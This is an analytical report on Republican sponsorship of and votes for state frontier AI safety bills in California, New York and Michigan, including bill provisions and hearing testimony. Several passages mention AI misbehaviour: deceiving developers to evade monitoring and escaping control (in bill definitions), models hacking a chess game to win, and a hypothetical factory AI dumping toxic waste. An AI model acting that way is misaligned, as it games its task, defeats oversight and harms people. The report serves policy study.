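# Republican sponsors and supporters of state frontier AI safety bills

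## What the bills require and what counts as Republican support

A frontier AI safety bill requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent or disclose risks of large-scale harm. These bills usually make a developer publish a plan for handling severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, and many also protect employees who report safety concerns. Several US state legislatures have considered them since 2024. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact one, after California and New York, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Democrats wrote the best-known bills, but some Republican legislators voted for them, and two Republicans, Sarah Lightner in Michigan and Doug Fiefia in Utah, introduced their own.

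Most state AI legislation does not concern frontier AI safety. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a newsletter on state legislatures, counts 1,054 AI-related bills across the 50 states in the 2025 sessions. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes most state AI laws and proposals as aimed at bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Deepfake bills regulate content. Vermont's legislature, for example, passed one in 2025 that requires a disclaimer on synthetic political material in the 90 days before an election. Chatbot bills regulate conversations, as in Maine, where businesses must tell consumers that they are talking to a machine. Algorithmic discrimination bills cover any organization that uses AI tools, such as an employer screening job applicants. Frontier AI safety bills apply only to the few companies that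 build the largest models, so a Republican vote for a deepfake bill is not evidence of support for them.

### The usual parts of a bill

Whether a bill applies to a developer depends first on how much computation is used to train its models. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's note, puts the number of models above it at a handful in 2026, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics of California's 2024 bill thought the threshold would become outdated because it might cover routine development while missing smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

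Drafters usually add a financial test, based on either the cost of training or the developer's revenue. A young company that trains a huge model with investors' money but has sold almost nothing would face the full requirements under a cost test and lighter ones under a revenue test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's current law, which has a revenue test, covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

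The bills also cover only certain kinds of harm. The enacted text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

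The main requirement is a safety plan, which SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework. In it, a large developer describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The state prescribes no standard for any of this, as the official analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) points out. But the developer must comply with the plan it has published, and the state can fine it for a breach. A company can still write an undemanding plan, though if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

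The state learns from incident reports when something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, reportable incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, and a model that, outside a test designed to provoke the behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Earlier bills also counted events that showed an increased risk of catastrophe, even if no one was harmed.

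Whistleblower clauses bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who report concerns to the authorities. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. New York legislators dropped the clause from their bill before passing it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, explained that state labor law already covered most of the same conduct, MultiState reported.

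Independent audits have been the hardest requirement to keep in negotiation. Legislators cut them from SB 53 and from the New York bill, where the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Illinois kept them and will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. In California and New York, the state attorney general enforces the law and can sue for civil penalties.

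### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote the first bill, California's SB 1047. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September. Newsom then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report supplied the principles for Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on September 29, 2025. In New York, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment replacing its text. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

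The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required much more than disclosure. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause or enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophe, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Companies operating large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A new Board of Frontier Models was to approve regulations that kept the thresholds current.

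SB 53 contains none of those duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) called that bill's requirements "not onerous", and the committee later described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Under SB 1047, a judge might have had to rule on whether a model was too dangerous to release, whereas under SB 53 the judge mostly compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own plan.

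SB 53 also has lower maximum fines than SB 1047. SB 1047 set fines as a share of the computing cost of training, so for a model at the $100 million minimum they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could seek them only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, but a developer can be fined just for failing to produce a required document. In July 2025, the privacy committee voted 10–0 for a stricter version of SB 53. Later amendments removed audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million.

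The RAISE Act's requirements initially fell between those of the two California bills. The text that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk but had no shutdown duty. Hochul objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one with the agreed changes. The second bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted most of SB 53's definitions and duties. It dropped the release ban, kept a short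 deadline for incident reports and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to administer the law.

| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53, as signed (2025) | RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act, as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; also some smaller models derived from these | Over 10^26 operations |
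| Who bears the full duties | Developers of such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $100 million in total frontier training costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
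| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower clause | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical risks | None | None |
| Mandatory outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

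### Which acts count as support

Some ways of backing a bill reveal far more than others about what a legislator wants. From most to least revealing, they are sole sponsorship, cosponsorship, a floor speech in favor, a yes vote on the final text, a yes vote in committee or on an early version, and abstention.

A sole sponsor (the author, in California's usage) has chosen the subject and taken on defending the text. Lightner and Fiefia both introduced bills of this kind. Cosponsors also sign by choice, but signing takes little effort and doesn't show which clauses they liked. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, appear among the sponsors on the New York State Senate's print of the RAISE Act. LegiScan, a service that records state bills and votes, lists only Democrats as sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 and labels both bills "partisan". That label describes only the sponsors,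 so a bill labeled partisan can still receive Republican votes.

A floor speech ranks below these forms of support because it doesn't commit the speaker to any further work. But it may be the only public statement of reasons from a legislator who did not write the bill. A yes vote on final passage doesn't include reasons, but the text is settled by then and the member is choosing whether it should become law.

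Early votes lack that advantage. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, but accepted the Assembly's changes (a concurrence vote) by only 29 to 8 in September. Three of the 40 senators did not vote in May, so at least five of the eight September opponents had voted yes then. They did not necessarily change their minds about AI, because the May vote came before the working group published the report on which the final text is based.

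SB 1047, by contrast, became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzed the April version, which required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities and, if they concluded they could, to certify that under penalty of perjury. That requirement was gone by August, so a yes vote in that committee was a vote for a stricter bill than the one Newsom vetoed. Votes for New York's 2026 amendment are hard to interpret for a different reason. The amendment replaced a harsher text with a milder one, so opponents of AI regulation had as good a reason to vote for it as supporters did.

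Procedural votes are even weaker evidence of support. In May 2024 a California Senate committee voted 7–0 to place SB 1047 on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, among the seven. The vote decided only whether the bill would wait on the list until the committee chose which bills to release. Many bills die there, so even a senator who opposed SB 1047 had no reason to vote no. The roll call therefore doesn't show that Jones and Seyarto supported the bill.

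Abstention comes last because outsiders can rarely tell it from absence. Fourteen Assembly members cast no vote when SB 53 passed that chamber 59–7, and the tally does not show which of them were absent and which chose not to vote. In California a bill needs a majority of all members, present or not, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting no. At most, an abstention suggests that a member preferred not to go on record against the bill.

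How much a Republican's sponsorship or vote shows depends partly on which party controls the legislature. Democrats held both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when these bills came up. A Republican in Sacramento or Albany rarely decides a bill's fate, since the Democrats can pass it alone if they stay together. A yes vote therefore commits the member to little, but the member could usually have voted no without changing the result. Michigan had a Republican House and a Democratic Senate from January 2025, so a Republican sponsor there needs Democratic votes to get a bill through the Senate. Republicans held both chambers in Utah, where a Republican can pass a bill without Democratic votes if enough fellow Republicans support it.

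## Republicans who voted for Democratic bills in California and New York

Few California Republicans voted for the final texts of SB 1047 and SB 53. In the Assembly, two of 17 Republicans supported SB 1047 in August 2024, and four of 20 supported SB 53 in September 2025. In New York, at least 33 Republicans voted for the RAISE Act in June 2025, although it was stricter than SB 53. One of the Californians, Devon Mathis, argued for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, and several news outlets quoted his speech. Roll calls don't record reasons, so for most of the others the vote is the main evidence of their views.

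### SB 1047 in the California Assembly

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists Mathis and Marie Waldron among the yes votes, and a California State Assembly seating chart (2024) lists both as Republicans. Nine Republicans voted no: Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis. The other six (Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey) did not vote.

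Those six probably abstained, since all of them voted on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047. Most Republicans therefore withheld their support, but only about half of the caucus voted against the bill.

Seven Democrats also voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Irwin had voted for an earlier version in committee. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, and 46 Democrats voted yes, so SB 1047 would have passed without votes from Mathis and Waldron.

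Mathis, who represented Visalia in the Central Valley, said Big Tech should play "by some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. He also described the harm he wanted to prevent, saying "The last thing we need is for a power grid to go out" and giving water systems as another example.

Mathis also answered the objection that the bill would hold back the industry. California Insider's *Newsom Considering California's AI Regulation Bill* quotes him as "frankly sick of hearing" that legislators were going to stop the growth of technology. He said they were not, but that companies had to be "responsible players". The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes the same passage, with Mathis calling for "guardrails".

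The power grid example closely matches one of the bill's critical harms, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Mathis's argument requires only that someone could use a powerful model to attack a utility and that the model's developer could make this harder, not that an AI system might escape human control.

Mathis's other votes that day suggest that he was not generally inclined to side with Democrats. He voted against at least eight of their bills, on subjects from public libraries to juvenile justice. One was AB 2655, which required large online platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated election content. He opposed that bill on the same afternoon that he supported SB 1047, so a general preference for regulating AI cannot explain his support.

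Waldron, who represented Valley Center in San Diego County, crossed party lines more often than Mathis. She voted for four of the eight bills he opposed and did not vote on AB 2655, so her vote for SB 1047 stands out less than his. The journal does not give a reason for her vote on SB 1047.

### The Republicans who voted no

Six of the nine Republican opponents had already dealt with SB 1047 in committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the votes by name in its analysis of the bill. No Republican voted yes in any of the three Assembly committees that heard it:

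| Assembly committee | Result | Republicans voting no | Republicans not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0 | None | Dixon, Hoover, Joe Patterson |
| Judiciary | 9–1 | Dixon | Joe Patterson, Sanchez |
| Appropriations | 11–3 | Dixon, Sanchez, Ta | Jim Patterson |

All six then voted no on the floor, their opposition hardening even as the bill became milder. Until August, SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that could charge developers fees. The state estimated that the division and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Amendments on August 19 removed the division and the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. If the members had objected only to a new bureaucracy or the threat of criminal liability, some of them might have changed their position.

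The roll calls do not record legislators' reasons for their votes, but the official analysis of SB 1047 summarizes business groups' objections. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of its high-risk uses. It called the requirements vague and objected that developers could be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. The coalition said this would discourage innovation and make AI business "too risky in California".

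That last argument is close to the one Mathis said he was tired of hearing, so it was evidently circulating among legislators. But seven Democrats also voted no, and the nine Republicans who did may not have shared the Chamber's reasons.

### SB 1047 in the California Senate

The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 to 1. Only two of the eight Republican senators, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted yes. Shannon Grove cast the one no vote, and the other five (Brian Dahle, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello and Kelly Seyarto) did not vote. Two Democrats, Ben Allen and Marie Alvarado-Gil, also did not vote. Open States, a service that publishes legislative votes, listed Alvarado-Gil as a Democrat that month, but she joined the Republicans in August.

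On May 16, Jones and Seyarto's committee voted on releasing the bill from the suspense file. This was the committee's first vote that tested support for the bill. Five Democrats voted yes, and Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records neither a yes nor a no from the two Republicans.

Ochoa Bogh and Wilk supported a stricter version of the bill than Mathis and Waldron did. The May text still contained the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. Their votes are therefore stronger evidence that they accepted regulation of AI developers, but weaker evidence of their views on the bill that reached the governor.

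The Senate voted on that final text at the end of August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the result as 29–9, while other accounts give 30–9. The office called the vote bipartisan, which implies at least one Republican yes, apparently from Wilk. Republican support in the Senate was thin at both stages, but opposition became much more visible. Most Republicans who did not support the bill in May had stayed silent, whereas the August vote had nine votes against it.

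### SB 53's two votes in the California Senate

The Senate's 37–0 vote in May 2025 makes SB 53 look far more popular with Republicans. At least seven of the ten Republican senators must have voted yes. Even Grove, the only senator to vote against SB 1047 in May 2024, did not vote against SB 53.

But the version they voted on in May 2025 mainly would have protected employees of AI developers who reported critical risks and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It did not yet have the provisions that later made it a frontier AI safety law, which require developers to write safety plans and report incidents to the state.

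Wiener added those duties in July, so the 29–8 concurrence vote in September was the first time the full Senate had voted on them.

A senator could consistently vote yes in May and no in September. Protecting whistleblowers burdens a company little unless it has something to hide, and a plan for a computing cluster requires nothing of developers.

The September tally does not show which eight senators voted no. The chamber had 30 Democrats and ten Republicans, so the vote could have been nearly party-line. If all eight opponents were Republicans, at most two Republicans voted yes. Either way, the 37–0 vote is poor evidence of Republican support for the law that Newsom signed.

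### SB 53 in the California Assembly

The Assembly's only floor vote on SB 53 was on the expanded text, so it is a better test. The bill passed 59–7 late in the evening of September 12, 2025. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists four Republicans among the yes votes: Dixon, Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. All seven no votes came from Republicans: Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Wallis.

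The other nine Republicans did not vote. They were probably not absent in this case either, since all nine had voted on the previous bill, and shortly before that the Assembly had ordered its doors closed and absent members brought in. Five Democrats also did not vote.

Republicans split on SB 53, with nearly twice as many voting no as yes. On the same day, all 20 of them voted against SB 63, a transportation bill that Wiener had also written, so their votes on SB 53 cannot have been simply a reaction to its author. The 55 Democratic yes votes were more than enough to pass SB 53 without Republican support.

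The four supporters did not back all technology regulation. Dixon, Sanchez and Johnson voted against SB 295, which would have restricted pricing algorithms shared by competing companies. The bill failed later that night. Dixon, Sanchez and Gonzalez had also opposed SB 57, a bill about the costs that data centers impose on other electricity customers.

Twelve Republicans served in the Assembly for both the SB 1047 and the SB 53 votes. None of them moved toward opposition:

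| SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Dixon, Sanchez |
| No | Did not vote | Alanis, Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta |
| No | No | Hoover, Wallis |
| Did not vote | Did not vote | Chen, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey |

Dixon's position changed the most. She had abstained on SB 1047 once, then voted against it three times, twice in committee and once on the floor. Sanchez had abstained once and voted no twice. The journal does not record a reason for either switch, but SB 53 was milder and addressed several of the Chamber of Commerce's complaints about SB 1047.

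Democrats moved in the same direction. Of the seven who had opposed SB 1047, four were still in the Assembly. Three of them (Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia) voted for SB 53, and the fourth, Bains, did not vote. A milder text would explain the movement in both parties, which an explanation specific to Republicans would not.

Most of the opposition to SB 53 came from newcomers. Eight Republicans had joined the Assembly since the SB 1047 vote, and five of them voted no. The five included Macedo, who held Mathis's former seat, and DeMaio, who held Waldron's. Mathis and Waldron were the two Republicans who had supported SB 1047. Gonzalez and Johnson, who were also newcomers, voted yes. Johnson had won a special election weeks earlier.

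### The RAISE Act in New York

According to secondary accounts, the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1 in June 2025, and the Assembly passed it 119–22. These totals do not include a party breakdown, but Democrats held only 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republicans in the Senate and 16 in the Assembly must have voted yes.

The true Assembly figure could be considerably higher. If Republicans cast all 22 no votes and every member who did not vote was a Democrat, 25 of the 47 Republicans voted yes. The Senate figure is much less uncertain because only one senator voted no and at most four did not vote.

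| Vote | Republicans in chamber | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate, May 2024 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | 17 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 22 | At least 17 | At most 1 | At most 4 |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 47 | At least 16 | At most 22 | At most 9 |

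New York Republicans were much more likely to vote yes than California Republicans. The content of the bills does not explain the difference. California's SB 53 required less of developers, so it should have won a larger share of Republican votes if Republicans in both states had judged the bills only on that basis.

Part of the difference may come from how the two legislatures vote. New York's chambers often use a fast roll call, in which the clerk counts all members present as voting yes unless they signal otherwise. A New York Republican with no strong view may therefore be recorded as a supporter, while a similar California Republican would be recorded as not voting. The vote totals do not show whether the chambers used this method for the RAISE Act.

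For that reason, the bill's two Republican Senate sponsors, Borrello and Palumbo, showed clearer support for it than colleagues who only voted for it when it passed 58–1.

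## Michigan: Sarah Lightner's bill

Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport who chairs the Michigan House Judiciary Committee, introduced House Bill 4668 on June 24, 2025. The bill, titled the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act, would make the largest AI developers publish and follow safety plans, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. It would also make them hire outside auditors, which neither of those laws requires. On the same day, Lightner introduced HB 4667, which would send people to prison for using AI to commit crimes. The full House has not voted on either bill. HB 4668 moved between three committees until March 2026 and has apparently not advanced since.

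### Which developers and risks the bill covers

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) applies to "large developers", which are companies that meet two tests. The company must have developed a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model) using at least $5 million of computing power, and the foundation models it developed in the previous 12 months must have used at least $100 million of computing power in total. The $100 million test decides almost every case, because a company could meet it and fail the other only by training more than 20 models that each used less than $5 million of computing power. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI As Its Creators Struggle To Control*, a report from the Lansing news service MIRS, mistakenly presents the two tests as alternatives, which would bring in any company that had trained a single $5 million model.

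Both tests count only computing power, priced at US cloud rates, and exclude salaries and data. Because of the 12-month window, a company that trained a very large model and then trained nothing for a year would apparently no longer be covered by the law, even if it were still selling the model. Neither test depends on where the company is based or where it trains its models.

The bill defines a "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will lead to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Much as under SB 53, the harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack counts even if the model only assists it.

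Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not list a model's escape from human control as a separate kind of incident, but developers would still have to explain how their testing accounts for that possibility.

Several accounts understate the bill's damage threshold. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a nonpartisan analysis for House members, puts it at $1 million. Anna Liz Nichols of the news site Michigan Advance and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) both put it at $100 million. A legislator who relied on the agency's figure would have thought the bill covered harms a thousand times smaller than it does.

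### What developers would have to do

Under the bill, a large developer's safety plan would cover much the same subjects as one under SB 53. As with SB 53, the state would enforce the company's own plan instead of setting a standard. The plan would have to state what level of critical risk the company considers intolerable, why, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 and the RAISE Act on incident reporting. Those laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the state, whereas HB 4668 lets each developer decide in its plan when and to whom it will report them.

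Lightner's bill is stricter on routine disclosure. At least every 90 days, a developer would have to publish a report with the conclusions of its recent risk assessments. If its most dangerous model had changed since the last report, the developer would have to assess that model's capabilities, even if the model was unreleased. An outside auditor would check compliance every year and identify any parts of the developer's plan that were too vague to check. This would give companies a reason to write specific plans.

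The whistleblower clause is broader than SB 53's. It covers all employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. Michigan developers would also have to let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

If the bill were in force, a company that had just trained one model with $120 million of computing power would meet both of the bill's criteria, so it would need a published safety plan before release. If the company's tests then showed that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its plan required new safeguards and retesting after such a result, it would have to do both before releasing the model. The bill itself would not prohibit the release. The company would also have to keep the test results for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat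 the tests.

After the release, the company's next report would have to explain why it released the model and what safeguards it had put in place. Each report covers a period that ends 30 days before publication, so the public might wait one to four months for that explanation. The auditor would later check whether the second round of tests had taken place. If it had not, the attorney general could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the computing power.

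Suppose also that an engineer told the attorney general that the model posed a critical risk, and the company fired her for it. She could sue within 90 days for damages and her job back. The company could be fined at most $500 for retaliating, so the lawsuit would be the main deterrent.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer's activities if they presented an imminent critical risk, even when the developer had followed its plan exactly.

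### The companion bill on AI crimes

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) would create three felonies. Possessing, developing, deploying or modifying an AI system with intent to use it to commit another crime would carry eight years in prison. So would developing, deploying or modifying a system and then using it to further a crime. Supplying AI systems while intending that someone else use them for crime would carry four years. The terms would be mandatory, without parole or probation, and in addition to any sentence for the other crime.

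Nichols compares this to Michigan's felony firearm law, which adds a penalty when someone has a gun while committing a felony. HB 4667 is broader because it applies to any other crime, including a minor one.

Lightner's HB 4667 would punish people who set out to commit a crime with AI. A developer that released a general-purpose model in good faith would not commit a felony under the bill if a customer misused it. Her other bill, HB 4668, would regulate companies whose models might make mass harm easier, even though the companies intend none. Neither bill depends on the other's passage, so legislators could support the criminal penalties without accepting the duties on developers.

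### Lightner's reasons and the June hearing

The Judiciary Committee first heard the bills on a Wednesday, apparently June 25, 2025, the day after Lightner introduced them. *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025), the House Fiscal Agency's summary of HB 4667, is also dated June 25.

Lightner's quoted remarks from the hearing were about HB 4667. According to MIRS, she said that under the bill, the law would treat AI as "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty". Her example was a scammer who uses AI to imitate a granddaughter's voice and takes thousands of dollars from the grandmother. Lightner acknowledged that prosecutors could already charge the scammer with fraud, but argued that no state criminal law fully captured the use of AI as a weapon. Without such a law, she said, "we leave our most vulnerable residents, like a grandma, in legal limbo".

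That argument does not explain HB 4668, because a voice-cloning scam would fall far below the bill's thresholds and a scammer could use a small company's model. Neither MIRS nor Nichols quotes Lightner on why large developers need safety plans. Her sponsorship is strong evidence that she wanted such a law, but two witnesses made the detailed public case for it.

Andrew Doris, a senior policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., testified that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control" and could help people carry out major cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He said the largest companies already had voluntary safety plans, but growing competition would tempt them to cut corners. By this argument, a legal requirement mainly preserves what companies already do and stops a careless competitor from gaining an advantage.

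The other witness was Daniel Kroth, a Michigan native and senior researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Kroth told the committee about AI models that, when told to win at chess, had hacked the game instead of playing better. "Hacking to win at chess is almost funny," he said, but it would be much less funny if the opponent were a healthcare or industrial control system. He also imagined an AI system assigned to make a factory more efficient, which might discharge toxic waste into a river to save on waste management without being told to. In both examples, a model pursues an ordinary goal by harmful means. HB 4667 could not address that danger because no one intends a crime.

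Douglas Wozniak, a Republican on the committee, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime, and Kroth replied that the company or developer "can be held accountable". HB 4668 would do less than that answer suggests, because it would let the state fine a company for breaking the rules on plans, reports and audits but would not give victims of a model's actions a new right to sue. Brian BeGole, another committee Republican, asked who would police the developers, and Doris pointed to the attorney general's power to seek fines.

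Kelly Breen, a Democrat, raised the sharpest objections in MIRS's account. She said that attaching an eight-year felony to "any crime" might catch someone making a prank call to a bar. Lightner answered, "This is a starting point." The exchange suggests that Lightner was open to amending HB 4667, but it doesn't show which parts of HB 4668 she would have given up.

Breen also asked about conflicts with federal law, since the Trump administration had signaled that it did not want states to regulate AI. Doris said his group would support the same bill in Congress, but that Congress was moving too slowly.

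### The bill's path through the House

On September 10, 2025, the Judiciary Committee voted 10–0 to report HB 4668 to the House. Michigan's *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) lists six Republicans (Lightner, Wozniak, Harris, DeBoyer, Johnsen and Schuette) and four Democrats (Breen, Tyrone Carter, Hope and Scott) voting yes. BeGole had an excused absence.

The committee recommended sending HB 4668 to the Committee on Communications and Technology, and the House agreed the next day. The committee did not recommend that the House pass the bill. By contrast, the same journal shows that the committee reported a mental health bill, HB 4596, "with the recommendation that the bill then pass", and only the six Republicans voted for that report. Members who doubted HB 4668 had less reason to vote no, because another committee would still have to consider it.

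HB 4668 spent a week in its second committee, Communications and Technology. On September 18, the House moved it and 12 other bills from there to four committees, according to that day's *Journal of the House of Representatives*. HB 4668 went to Regulatory Reform, along with bills on children's social media accounts, online adult content and rental agreements. The House recorded no debate on the bills' merits when it moved them, so the transfer is not a sign that members had turned against Lightner's bill.

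Online trackers differ on what happened next. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* and BillTrack50's *MI HB4668* list nothing after the September transfer to Regulatory Reform. LegiList's *HB 4668* shows that the House sent the bill back to Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026, and LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* also lists a referral on that date. The March entry is more likely to be current. LegiPlex's label for the September 2025 committee report, "Report Pass", is misleading because the official journal shows only a recommendation to refer the bill.

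The return to Communications and Technology also looks like part of a general reshuffle. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows that the rental agreement bill went to Regulatory Reform and back on the same two dates.

In May 2026 the committee heard testimony on a bill by another Republican, Jaime Greene, to create a board overseeing state agencies' use of AI, according to *Committee Hears Testimony on AI Legislation* (Gullett, 2026). Greene's bill concerns the government's own conduct, so it would put no safety duties on AI developers.

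By late September, the House was winding down before the general election (Jackson, 2026, *House lawmakers consider several items during wind down to general election*). As of December 2026, HB 4668 still appears to be in the Communications and Technology Committee. It will die unless the House and the Democratic-controlled Senate pass it before the legislature's two-year term ends that month. If it dies, a legislator will have to reintroduce it. Its main duties were to begin on January 1, 2026, so a new version would need new dates.

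HB 4667 has made even less progress. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, which Lightner chairs.

### Was the bill bipartisan?

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* reported on July 11, 2025, that HB 4668 had attracted bipartisan support. No legislator had voted on the bill by then, and Lightner is its only sponsor, so it lacked a common and easy sign of support from the other party. Michigan legislators often cosponsor each other's bills. For example, one public health bill introduced on September 11 had 27 sponsors, including the Republicans Greene and Wozniak and the Democrats Hope and Scott.

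The September committee vote provides some evidence for the description, since four Democrats voted yes and none voted no. But the vote was only to send the bill to another committee, so it is weak evidence that those Democrats, or the five Republicans who voted with Lightner, wanted the bill to become law.

### The free-market objection

The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, opposed both bills, predicting that they would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". It argued that California's regulations had already put American companies at a disadvantage and that a "Lansing Effect" would add to the burden. It also contrasted the bills with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which emphasized innovation.

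HB 4668 is unlikely to cause such an exodus. A company could not escape its duties by moving, because neither spending test mentions location, although the Center described it as a bill for "AI developers in Michigan". Even a developer in China would have to comply if it met the thresholds, though Michigan would struggle to enforce the law there. Few companies spend $100 million a year on computing power for new models, and the best-known ones are all headquartered outside Michigan. A Michigan startup or a manufacturer using someone else's model would have no duties under the bill.

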